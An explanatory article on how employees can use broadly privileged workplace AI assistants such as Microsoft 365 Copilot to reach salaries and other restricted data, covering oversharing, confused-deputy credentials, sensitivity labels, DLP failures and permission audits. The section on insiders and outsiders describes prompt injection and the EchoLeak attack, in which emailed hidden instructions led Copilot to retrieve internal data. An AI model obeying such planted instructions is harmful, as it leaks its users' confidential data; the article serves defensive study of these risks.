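# Using broadly privileged workplace AI assistants to bypass organizational access controls

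## How workplace assistants get access to company data

A workplace AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to answer employees' questions from their company's own material. Prominent examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business editions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise. These assistants reach files, mail, chats and databases through connectors, links that let them read from another system or act in it. An employee can ask what the travel policy allows, or have the assistant find last year's contract with a supplier and draft a renewal.

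The same systems hold salaries, medical notes and plans for layoffs, which the company keeps from most of its staff. An employee may be able to use the assistant to get information that the company's access rules, or the duties of their job, would otherwise keep from them.

Omar and Priya are hypothetical employees of the same company. Omar is an engineer with no payroll duties, and Priya is a payroll analyst. They use the same assistant, and Omar wants to know what a colleague earns.

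### Entitlements and roles

An entitlement is a right to read certain data or perform a certain action. Companies usually record entitlements to a file in an access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups who may use it. The list for a payroll spreadsheet might name only the group "Payroll". In many systems, whoever controls a file can add names to its list. This is convenient, but it also lets lists diverge from what the company wants, since nobody with a view of the whole company approves each change.

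In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objected to leaving such decisions to individual users. They argued that many organizations own the information their staff use, so staff should not be free to pass on access to it. Under role-based access control, administrators grant entitlements to job roles, and people get the entitlements of their role. For example, a doctor can prescribe medicine but cannot hand that right to a nurse.

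Ferraiolo and Kuhn set out three rules. A person must have an active role before doing anything, the organization must have authorized that role for the person, and it must have authorized the action for that role. They write the last rule as exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)). AR(s) is the role that subject s is currently using, TA is the set of transactions authorized for a role, and s can execute transaction t only if t is in that set. If the payroll system receives a request from the assistant's own account, s is the assistant, so the system checks the assistant's role instead of Omar's.

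Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should hold only the entitlements its task needs, because neither can misuse an entitlement it does not hold. To apply it, an administrator works out what the task is and grants only the smallest set of entitlements needed to do it.

Separation of duties splits a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example that someone who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A company can enforce this statically, by never giving both roles to the same person, or dynamically, by letting an employee hold both roles but not approve a pay run that they prepared. Ferraiolo and Kuhn observe that the dynamic version has to check the user's identity as well as the role. An assistant that sends everyone's requests through one shared account can remove that identity information,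 so the payroll system cannot tell whether the same person prepared and approved a pay run.

### From question to answer

Suppose Priya asks the assistant which staff moved to a new pay grade in March. She has already signed in, and every later check depends on the identity from that sign-in. Copilot is subject to the same multifactor authentication and device rules that a company sets for its other Microsoft services. Some products require more sign-ins. In ChatGPT, users sign in to their own account for each connected app that requires one, according to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*.

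In the common design, called retrieval-augmented generation, the assistant then searches company material for each question instead of relying on the model's training. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for an email assistant. The software has already converted every message and attachment into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. It converts the question in the same way, picks the handful of items with the closest vectors, and places snippets from them before the question in the text sent to the model. Microsoft calls this grounding, and Copilot does it through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to a customer's mail, files, chats and calendars.

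If Omar asked about salaries, a search that ranked by relevance alone would give him the salary table. The software therefore also has to remove any results the searcher isn't allowed to open, which is called permission trimming. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes one method, for a search service from Amazon's cloud business that can cover Google Drive. Each time the service crawls the drive, it copies the documents' access control lists. When someone asks a question, the service filters the candidate documents against those copies, then checks current permissions for the remaining ones with Google Drive in case the person has lost access since the last crawl.

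To crawl and check on everyone's behalf, the service uses an account with authority delegated across the whole company's domain. That account can read far more than any one employee can, and the service relies on trimming to narrow the results. The service also doesn't authenticate anybody. It filters on whatever identity the customer's application passes to it, so AWS warns customers not to treat the filter as a security boundary. If a faulty application attached Priya's identity to Omar's question, Omar would get Priya's results.

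Trimming also needs permission data. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the software can copy permissions automatically from some sources, such as SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. For other sources, developers must attach permissions to each document themselves. Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* tells administrators of Gemini Enterprise to upload the ACLs and to switch on access control when they create the data store. If they skip this, search still works but does not trim the results.

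Another design queries the source directly. On October 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had retired ChatGPT's administrator-managed sync connectors. It pointed customers to apps that query Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time, with each user's existing permissions applied.

The model then writes a reply from the question and the passages. It has no ACL to check at this stage, and anything in its input can appear in its output, so the decision about what Omar may learn has to come earlier. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in companies, argues more generally that policy enforcement comes too late if it begins only after the agent has generated a response.

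Employees sometimes ask the assistant to carry out a task. If Priya tells it to correct a colleague's bank details, the assistant sends a command through a connector to the payroll system, which requires a sign-in before it accepts the command. With end-user credentials, the sign-in is Priya's own, so the assistant can do only what she can. Microsoft suggests this setting for agents that fetch data only the user may see or that work on the user's behalf. The connector can instead use a stored sign-in that belongs to the assistant or to another person.

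### Three routes to a salary

In route A, Omar's own permissions are too broad. Months ago, someone in human resources exported the salary table to a spreadsheet, put it in a folder open to the whole company, and forgot about it. When Omar asks the assistant what his colleague earns, the trimming step correctly finds that he may open the spreadsheet and lets the assistant use it. Security staff call the underlying mistake oversharing, which means giving people technical access to data that the organization did not intend them to have. This can happen with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can surface any company data the user has permission to view.

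Omar could have opened that spreadsheet on any day since the export, but he didn't know it was there. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (2024), which describes the chip maker NVIDIA's internal chatbots, warned that better search can raise the risk of exposing badly secured content. Respecting access control lists (ACLs) was necessary but could not fix an ACL that was wrong. NVIDIA also classified documents by sensitivity and kept the sensitive ones out of its chatbots.

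In route B, the assistant's credentials give it wider access than Omar has. He is not an authorized user of the payroll database, so he cannot open it directly. But the assistant signs in with a powerful account of its own or with the sign-in of the person who built the agent, which Microsoft allows through maker-provided credentials in its agent-building tool, Copilot Studio. The database checks that account's permissions and returns the figure, which the assistant passes to Omar.

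In a thread on Google's developer forum, *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a customer reported that a test user with limited rights could read a database table through the assistant. A reply attributed this to the separate service account that Gemini Enterprise uses to query the database. The evidence is limited to one user's report and one forum answer, but it is consistent with Google Cloud's instructions, which require administrators to supply the access control lists (ACLs) for such tables.

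In route C, Omar gets restricted content through Priya, who is allowed to see salaries. She asks the assistant to improve a document that they are both editing. It searches with her permissions and adds a payroll figure to a paragraph that Omar can read. A shared conversation can have the same result.

In the other form of route C, a company fine-tunes a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own documents, and then offers it to all staff. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an employee outside human resources who queries a model fine-tuned on compensation policies. The scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible, given the earlier research they cite in which models reproduced their training data. Even a paraphrase would reveal the same facts as the original passage. Permission trimming doesn't help, because the assistant fetches no file whose access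 list it could check. Filters that scan replies for sensitive patterns cannot determine whether a reply drew on training data that the reader isn't allowed to see.

"Bypassing access controls", the common term for all of this, describes route A only loosely, because a system can permit access that a person's role does not. An ACL determines whether Omar's account can open a file. Whether he should read salaries as an engineer depends on his job, and the company may never have recorded this in a form that software can apply.

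Omar's account can open the forgotten spreadsheet, although his role forbids it. The access checks worked as configured. Omar got around the company's intention and the obscurity that had protected the file until search improved. Removing the assistant would leave the spreadsheet just as open. In the payroll case, neither Omar's account nor his role allows him to see the database, but he gets the figure anyway because the check ran against a different account. This is a bypass in the strict sense, and tightening Omar's own permissions would not prevent it. An investigator can usually tell the two cases apart by having Omar try to open the source without the assistant.

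Priya's system access also allows more than her role does. She can open every salary in the company because she needs them to run payroll, but the same ACL lets her look up her manager's salary out of curiosity. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, would have the search step check both whether a document is relevant and whether the user may use it for the purpose at hand. This would be difficult because the software may have only a typed question from which to infer that purpose.

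### Hardy's compiler

The fault in route B is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's staff also had the compiler write statistics on the use of programming language features to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

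The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler held the license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject any file outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and a person with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject BILL, but then somebody might have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when the staff added the license.

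Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and the license. The compiler could not specify which authority to use for a given file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, and the term now covers any program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks that authority.

Omar's case closely parallels the Tymshare one, with the assistant in place of the compiler and the payroll database in place of BILL. If anything, Omar's task is easier, because the Tymshare user had to learn the name of a file, whereas Omar only has to describe what he wants and the search will find it. Reading a salary is less harmful than destroying billing records, but a connector with permission to make changes would also allow the kind of damage Hardy described.

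Tymshare's remedy was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler open a file on the user's authority alone, so a request to write over BILL would fail. End-user credentials limit an assistant in much the same way. Hardy was not satisfied, because some applications soon needed more than two hats and programs needed authority over more than files. He preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a particular file and authorize the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, the user would give it another for the debugging output, and a user with no capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler. Access lists nonetheless remained the usual way to protect company files, and nearly forty years later *CAGE-1* still stresses that a user's access and an agent's access are not interchangeable.

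### Insiders and outsiders

In all three routes, Omar is an employee with a valid account. He asks the assistant on his own behalf or, in the shared-document route, reads what Priya's request put there. Much of the published work on attacks against assistants concerns outsiders who have no account and rely on prompt injection. They plant text in material that an assistant reads so that the assistant follows it as an instruction. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the startup Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, allowed this kind of attack. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot would retrieve sensitive internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

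Insider and outsider attacks overlap somewhat. An employee can plant instructions in a colleague's inbox as easily as a stranger can, and the attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe requires only the ability to send the victim an email. But an employee who does this is using an outsider's method, so the defenses against outsiders apply.

Those defenses do little to stop Omar. In an injection attack, the employee is the victim and the assistant works with the victim's entitlements. Limiting it to what the requester may see therefore does not stop the theft, and the defense has to detect instructions that came from somebody else. Omar types an ordinary question under his own name, so a filter for planted text would not flag it. Whether he gets the salary depends on entitlements that other people set up before he asked.

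## Microsoft 365 Copilot and files shared too widely

Much of the public evidence about route A, in which an employee's own permissions are too broad, concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organizations encounter when deploying it. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) cites Microsoft's figure of more than 30 million paid licenses, which is about 6.75% of the Microsoft 365 installed base.

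### What Copilot filters out

Copilot searches an index that Microsoft builds automatically from a company's text files in SharePoint. The whole company shares this index, so it can contain the text of both the salary table and the canteen menu. A second, personal index covers a user's own mailbox and the documents they have written, commented on or shared. Copilot can draw on both indexes when Omar asks a question, but Microsoft explains that he gets a result from the company-wide index only if he already has access to the file.

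Copilot can draw on a file if the person asking has permission to view it, and Microsoft notes that this can include broadly shared files that the person doesn't know about. Omar doesn't need to guess the file's wording either, because a question about pay can turn up a sheet headed "compensation".

Microsoft (2026) reports that Copilot cites SharePoint more than any other source of content, so what Omar can learn from Copilot depends heavily on how his colleagues have set up SharePoint. Most of them did so without Copilot in mind.

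### How a file ends up open to everyone

SharePoint keeps files in sites, which are shared workspaces for a department, a project or a team. People can set permissions on a site, a folder or a single file, and they can make mistakes at each level.

The mistake that exposes files most widely is sharing them with a built-in group named "Everyone except external users", which contains every employee. Anyone who controls a site can add this group from the same box they use to add a colleague, unless an administrator has hidden it. In a comment under an event notice that Gilbert (2025) posted on Microsoft's community site, a Microsoft employee confirmed that Copilot will return content open to this group unless the company has turned on a feature that prevents it. Employees don't need to have been sent the content first. A site owner can also expose files this widely by choosing a privacy setting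 that opens the site to the whole organization.

Any employee can use a SharePoint sharing link for "People in your organization", but the link gives an employee access to the file only once they open it. Until then, Copilot leaves the file out of that person's results. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) tested this with a document about a fictional camera, the Bunsen BX7, shared through a company-wide link. Asked about the camera from a second account, Copilot gave only generic text about digital cameras. After the link was opened from that account, Copilot found the document and used it in its answer.

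If someone in human resources posts such a link in a busy Teams chat, Copilot can quote the file to everyone who clicked the link, including those who clicked by mistake and closed the file at once. According to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, these links don't expire unless an administrator sets an expiration date, and Microsoft only began rolling out that setting in March 2026.

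A new file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, which inherits them from the site. Microsoft has observed that people don't always check who can open a folder before they upload something to it, so a confidential file can become widely readable because someone put it in the wrong folder. Inheritance can also be broken. If someone gives a folder its own permissions, perhaps to let another department read a single report, the folder can end up with a wider audience than the restricted library around it. An administrator who reviews the site's permissions may see only a short, appropriate list of names and miss that wider audience.

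Old memberships build up more slowly than the other problems. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article for IT administrators, describes how an employee changes jobs and keeps the old access "for a while" to help with the handover, then the help desk gets its next request and everyone forgets to remove the access. Suppose Omar spent six months building a tool for human resources two years ago and is still listed as a member of the project's team. He can still open the team's site, including files the team has added since he stopped working on the project.

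Writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) attributes most internal oversharing to configuration errors like these rather than to malice. Nobody complains about such errors at the time because a site works just as well when too many people can read it.

### What the press reported

Warnings were public by the summer of 2024. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted Jack Berkowitz of Securiti, which sells data governance software. Berkowitz said that at large firms with complicated SharePoint permissions, Copilots were "aggressively summarizing information" that people could technically open but shouldn't have been able to. Willison commented that this was a problem with AI systems "working exactly as advertised".

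The best-known account followed on November 21, 2024, when Business Insider reported that some customers had deployed Copilot and then discovered that employees could use it to read sensitive HR documents or an executive's inbox. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) reproduced a long passage of the article. Business Insider attributed the problem to lax permissions, such as IT departments choosing "allow all" for HR software instead of selecting specific users. Its source for the complaints, an unnamed Microsoft employee who knew about them, said, "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails." According to Best of AI's *Microsoft's Copilot has an oversharing problem* (2024), a summary of the article, some corporate customers had delayed their deployments.

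A Microsoft employee had little reason to invent complaints about a Microsoft product, and the company was then releasing tools and a guide to deal with oversharing. But the Slashdot passage names no customer and gives no example of a specific document and the permission that exposed it. Slashdot also noted that Marc Benioff, who runs the Microsoft competitor Salesforce, had drawn attention to the story.

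The part about HR documents fits the way SharePoint works. The part about the CEO's mail is harder to accept as told. A mailbox normally has one owner, and a misplaced upload doesn't make it readable to the whole company. An executive can give an assistant delegate access to the mailbox, but in November 2024 Microsoft supported Copilot only on a person's own primary mailbox and specifically excluded shared and delegate mailboxes. Even an employee authorized to open the CEO's inbox should not have been able to search it with Copilot. The Microsoft employee may have meant messages that somebody had saved as files in SharePoint, or may have been speaking imprecisely.

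Microsoft has since removed that limit. It announced that Copilot would work in delegate mailboxes from late September 2025, with the feature on by default. Microsoft's *Use Copilot in shared mailboxes and delegate mailboxes* (2026) explains how to ask for a summary of another person's recent mail, which requires full delegate access, not just permission to read a shared folder. If a company once gave a whole department full access to an executive's mailbox and forgot to withdraw it, Copilot could now produce roughly what the Microsoft employee described.

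Fortune returned to the subject on December 3, 2026, with *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). The article opens with a comedy sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Brenda and the file are fictional. Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, wrote the sketch and played both speaking parts.

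John's evidence that such things happen came from Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity. "We have seen many cases where agents have revealed material information to employees" without proper access, Bargury told him. Zenity sells software for monitoring AI agents inside companies and had raised $125 million that August. Its staff are well placed to see these cases, but the company earns more if customers worry about them. Bargury gave no number and named no customer. He spoke of agents in general, so some of his cases may belong to route B, in which the assistant has wider access than the employee.

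Neither article contains a case that an outsider could check. Both are believable because Microsoft's own documentation describes the mechanism, and anyone with two accounts and a carelessly shared file can reproduce it. The articles support the conclusion that employees have found restricted material with Copilot at some companies, but they don't show how often this happens or how much harm it has done.

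### The protection that came from effort

Redmond, who has written guides to Microsoft 365 for years, says most customers were unprepared when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023. Abandoned sites had piled up, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle", and "security happened through obscurity". The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) also observed that many organizations relied more on obscurity than on least privilege.

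To find the salary table by hand, Omar would have had to guess which site held it and then open one folder after another, without knowing whether the file existed. Someone mildly curious about a colleague's pay would give up or never start. Bargury told Fortune that people built business systems on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", but that an agent doesn't get frustrated or tired.

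The effort needed to find files also kept them from people who weren't looking for them. Petri gives the example of a finance analyst who has always been able to open a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses but has never looked for it. She asks Copilot to summarize compensation trends, a reasonable part of her job, and sees the bonus figures without meaning to.

The weak point in this argument is that employees could already search SharePoint before Copilot, and that search applied the same permissions. Several Slashdot readers said so. One asked whether administrators of Linux servers should also remove the standard commands for finding and reading files. Another recalled Delve, an earlier Microsoft product that had already exposed loose permissions. Copilot should therefore be compared with keyword search rather than with browsing folders by hand, which makes the difference smaller but still real.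 Keyword search returns a list of files to someone who has thought of the right words, while Copilot can match a loosely worded question, read the files and put the figure in its answer. Nobody quoted here measured how much additional restricted material employees see as a result.

A stronger objection, made in Petri's title, is that permissions caused the oversharing, not Copilot. On this view, Copilot reflects a company's security without weakening it, and the problem is years of neglected data management. One Slashdot reader compared Copilot to a sign advertising free water above a fountain that dispenses poison, where removing the sign would not remove the poison.

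This explanation is right about which setting was wrong and about the lasting fix. If somebody corrects the permissions on the spreadsheet, Omar can't get it through Copilot or in any other way.

But the objection is wrong if it means that Copilot makes no difference to the risk. The chance that Omar learns the salary is the chance that his account can open the file, multiplied by the chance that he finds it if he has access. If the file is a forgotten spreadsheet in an open folder, the first probability is 1. The second was small because the file was hard to find, and Copilot raises it. A company can reduce the risk by lowering either probability.

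Those who blame permissions tend to accept in their practical advice that Copilot adds to the risk. Petri concedes that obscurity was a "safety net" and recommends that administrators first keep Copilot away from HR, finance and legal sites, then repair the permissions there. Microsoft provides a setting for this, Restricted Content Discovery, which takes a site out of Copilot's reach without changing who can open its files. The setting would be unnecessary if only permissions mattered. Minasyan also writes that gaps in governance "become amplified" when a company adds Copilot.

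Some of the responsibility falls on whoever decided to deploy Copilot before cleaning up file permissions. Berkowitz thought that a perfectly clean Microsoft environment might avoid the problem, "but nobody has that". Petri says that during the early rollouts, IT staff knew the permissions were too broad and may have told their managers, but nobody scheduled the cleanup, partly because it was expensive.

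Obscurity is still not a good control. It did little to stop an employee with a grudge and plenty of time, and it left companies unable to tell whether anyone had already looked at the files. Another Slashdot reader doubted that staff who had read the CEO's mail would mention it. The lack of complaints before Copilot is therefore poor evidence that the files were safe.

### Labels as a second barrier

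A company that can't trust its permissions can also protect the file itself. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a document or email. The label may only mark the item, or it may also encrypt it and specify who can do what with the contents. The encryption stays with the file when somebody moves or emails it. If Priya's department had encrypted the salary table so that only payroll staff could read it, putting it in an open folder would not have exposed the figures to Omar.

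The permissions that come with encryption are called usage rights, and two of them matter most for Copilot. VIEW lets a person read the content. EXTRACT, which appears in the settings as "Copy and extract content", lets them copy text out of it. Microsoft makes Copilot depend on EXTRACT, which is sensible because an answer that quotes a document has in effect copied from it. If Omar has VIEW without EXTRACT, he can read the document, but Copilot can only give him a link to it, not summarize it. With the document open in Word, he can't use Copilot at all.

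Whether this barrier works depends on settings that administrators may have chosen before they considered Copilot. The default permission level for an encrypting label, Editor, includes EXTRACT. A label with the default settings therefore keeps out people without rights to the file but lets Copilot quote it to everyone who has them. For email, the "Do Not Forward" option withholds EXTRACT, while "Encrypt-Only" grants it. The person who encrypts an item always keeps every right to it, so Copilot can return it to them.

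Labeling a SharePoint site or Teams team as Confidential does not label the files inside it, though people often assume it does. The site label controls settings for the whole site, such as whether outsiders may join, and SharePoint does not copy it to the files. A salary table without its own label therefore stays unlabeled in a Confidential site. Copilot shows no label when it quotes the table, and a rule that looks for Confidential files will miss it.

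Copilot also doesn't currently recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, or labels on material that connectors bring in from outside Microsoft 365. Restrictions applied separately from a label can fail too. For example, if a document has the label "General", which doesn't encrypt, and its author separately restricted copying, Copilot Chat can still return its text to someone who has only VIEW permission.

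Companies that don't want to encrypt everything can instead use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which blocks certain uses of sensitive data according to rules the company writes. A DLP rule can bar Copilot from processing any file or email with a given label, whether or not the label encrypts it. People can still open these items themselves.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule. The writer sent a message labeled Confidential about a fictional Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. The rule worked, but the reply still confirmed that the reference existed, which might be enough to start a rumor if the project were a plan to close an office.

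### Fault CW1226324

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized messages labeled Confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though their companies had data loss prevention (DLP) policies to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue". Other mail folders did not appear to be affected.

Microsoft dates the problem to January 21, 2026. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says customers first reported it that day, but The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* found it unclear whether the date refers to those reports or to an update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued a service alert on February 3. Its log shows engineers identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of first recording the fault. The alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and few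 people noticed it until the news site BleepingComputer reported the story about two weeks later. On February 19 Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers, and expected to finish by its next update on February 24.

Microsoft later told reporters that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers. In the same statement, which appears in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the affected messages were ones the user had written and kept in desktop Outlook. The company said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see".

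This is plausible on the known facts. People can already open their own sent mail and drafts. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that sent messages presumably contain whole threads, including what other people wrote, but a user who quotes text in a reply has already received it. No report describes Copilot showing one employee's confidential mail to another.

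TechInformed noted that public copies of the incident record leave out when the defect began, how many customers it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed trust boundaries inside organizations. Microsoft did not answer, although its later statement amounts to a denial.

Microsoft's statement that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" is harder to accept. The access controls did remain intact, as far as anybody has shown. The data protection policies still existed, but Copilot processed messages that companies had instructed it not to process.

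Encryption would not have protected mail that users had written themselves, because the sender of an encrypted message always holds the EXTRACT usage right. For that mail, the DLP rule was the barrier that mattered. A company can have reasons to keep employees' own mail from their assistant that have nothing to do with who reads the answer. Minasyan mentions regulations that require organizations to keep personally identifiable information out of AI systems. Under a rule like that, the breach happens when Copilot processes the message, even if only its author sees the summary.

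CW1226324 is weak evidence that employees can use Copilot to get around access controls. Copilot acted only with Omar's own permissions, which were no wider than before, so he could not have used it to learn a colleague's salary unless the figure was already in his own mail. Headlines about Copilot "exposing" confidential mail are easy to misread as meaning that it showed people mail they had no permission to see.

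It is better evidence of how reliable the second barrier is. Many companies know that their permissions are too loose and use labels and DLP rules to restrict Copilot while they fix them. If an overshared file's label doesn't encrypt it, the DLP rule may be the only thing that keeps Copilot from using the file to answer an employee's question. If the same error had affected files in SharePoint, Copilot could have quoted the salary table to Omar despite its Confidential label, even though every permission check worked as configured.

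Customers had little chance of noticing the fault. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, who explains such policies to administrators for a living, had an affected account and learned of the fault from a reader's comment. Microsoft had fixed it by the time the writer ran the Project Bunny test. The writer wondered how Microsoft's testing had missed the fault, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and that folder seemed easy to test. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at AWS, told The Stack that a customer's security in such a system can be no stronger than the provider's latest code update.

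## Audits of excessive permissions: methods and findings

Labels and blocking rules help temporarily, but a company still has to correct the underlying permissions, and to do that it must know which files too many people can open. An oversharing audit looks for those files by comparing who can open each file with who should be able to.

### How an audit works

The auditor starts with an inventory of every site, folder and file, and who can access each one. A folder with its own permissions needs a separate entry, because the site's access list doesn't show who can access that folder. *How Microsoft Does IT* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Microsoft's IT department extracts data on all of the company's groups, group memberships, sites and files for this purpose.

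Access lists often name groups, and groups can contain other groups. The auditor expands these groups until only people are left, counting each person once even if they have access by several routes. For company-wide sharing links, the auditor separately counts the people who already have access through the link and everyone who would get access if a colleague forwarded it.

Next, software looks for sensitive content, using labels and patterns such as bank account numbers. It misses some sensitive files and flags others that aren't sensitive. Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI*, a guide to how the company manages its own files, warns that automated checks can miss a product's code name. Such checks might also flag a staff phone list as personal data, although the company wants everyone to have it.

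Comparing actual with intended access is usually the hardest step, because no system records what the company intended. Someone has to ask the site's owner whether a thousand people should be able to read a folder, and some sites have no owner. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 47% of 327 IT and security decision-makers surveyed by Syskit, a security governance firm, named ownerless teams, groups and sites as a key concern.

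The auditor then ranks the problems and has the worst ones fixed. The auditor repeats the inventory afterward because closing one route to a file can leave another open.

### One group on one folder

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 500 sensitive files on three sites. A person-file pair is one person and one file that person can open. If every permission were correct, there would be 6,500 pairs.

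| Site | Sensitive files | People who should have access | Intended pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Finance | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Legal | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | | 6,500 |

Someone in human resources now adds "Everyone except external users" to a folder that holds 40 of the 200 files on that site. Each of the 40 files had 10 readers and now has 1,000, which adds 40 × 990 = 39,600 pairs. This one access-list entry raises the company's total to 46,100, about seven times what it intended. Access to the other 460 files does not change.

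To measure excess permissions, the auditor counts the people who can open each sensitive file but shouldn't be able to, then adds up the counts for all the files. The general formula is E = Σ |A(f) \ I(f)|, where A(f) is the set of people who can open sensitive file f and I(f) is the set who should be able to.

Suppose also that Omar is still a member of the human resources site because of an old project. His membership lets him open the 160 files outside the shared folder, so E rises to 39,760. If the owner removes the company-wide group, E falls to 200 rather than zero, because Omar can still open all 200 files through his membership, including the 40 in the shared folder.

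The choice of unit can reverse the ranking. Omar's old membership exposes 200 files and the company-wide group exposes only 40, so a report that counts files would rank the membership first. A report that counts person-file pairs would rank the group first, by a factor of almost 200. Counting pairs is a better guide to how many people might come across something by accident, but it gives all of those people equal weight. If Omar is the one employee who wants to know a colleague's salary, his membership may matter more than its 200 pairs suggest.

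### Tools that repair and tools that hide

Redmond thinks the technical landscape is "very different" from the one customers faced in 2023, because Microsoft now provides a range of tools for this work. The main set is SharePoint Advanced Management, which Microsoft includes with Copilot. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) describes one of the set's reports, which covers permissions across a company's SharePoint sites and personal OneDrive storage, up to about a million sites. The report shows how many users can reach each site and checks for causes of broad access, such as broken inheritance, sharing links and the "Everyone except external users" group. An administrator can then send a site's owner an access review with details of individual files.

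Data risk assessments in Purview, Microsoft's data security and compliance software, start from the content and list items that may be overshared. Security staff can apply a label to an item, remove its sharing link or mark it as not at risk. They need the last option because the software can't determine whether an item, such as a phone list, is meant for everyone.

Neither report protects anything until somebody acts on it, and only some of the available actions change who can open a file. The table shows how each action affects an employee whose only access to the salary folder comes from the company-wide group.

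| Action | Can the employee still open the folder? | Can Copilot use it to answer them? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a permission report or risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Turn on restricted content discovery for the site | Yes | No |
| Bar Copilot from the files with a data loss prevention rule | Yes | No, if the rule catches the file |
| Turn on restricted access control for the site | No | No |
| Remove the company-wide group | No | No |

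Restricted content discovery covers agents as well as Copilot. In the example, it would leave E at 39,760 but greatly reduce the chance that anyone finds the files. Priya can also lose Copilot's help with her own payroll work, because the setting applies to the site rather than to particular people. In April 2026 Microsoft was testing a version that site administrators could manage themselves.

Restricted access control limits a site to a named group, even if somebody has overshared a folder inside it. If the company limited the human resources site to the 10 people who should have access, E would fall to zero at once, and Omar's old membership would no longer give him access. But the bad entry would still be on the folder's access list, so the company would need to remove it before relaxing the policy.

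Some clean-up features protect less than they seem to. A lifecycle policy can find an abandoned site, notify its owners and, if nobody answers, archive the site or make it read-only. Read-only status stops Omar from changing the salary table but not from reading it.

Ke and Minasyan recommend finding the high-risk sites first, then applying interim protections against Copilot, then fixing access. This order is sensible because asking hundreds of owners about their folders takes far longer than changing a setting. But a company might stop after the second step, because Copilot no longer produces embarrassing answers and nobody complains. It would then be relying on obscurity again, and any other search tool that used employees' own permissions could still find the files.

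### How Microsoft audits itself

Microsoft describes itself as the first large enterprise to deploy Copilot. Its guide puts as much weight on preventing new oversharing as on finding existing oversharing. Any full-time employee can create a workspace, but at first, only its owner and members can access it. Each workspace must also have a sensitivity label, and according to the guide, Microsoft deletes those that don't.

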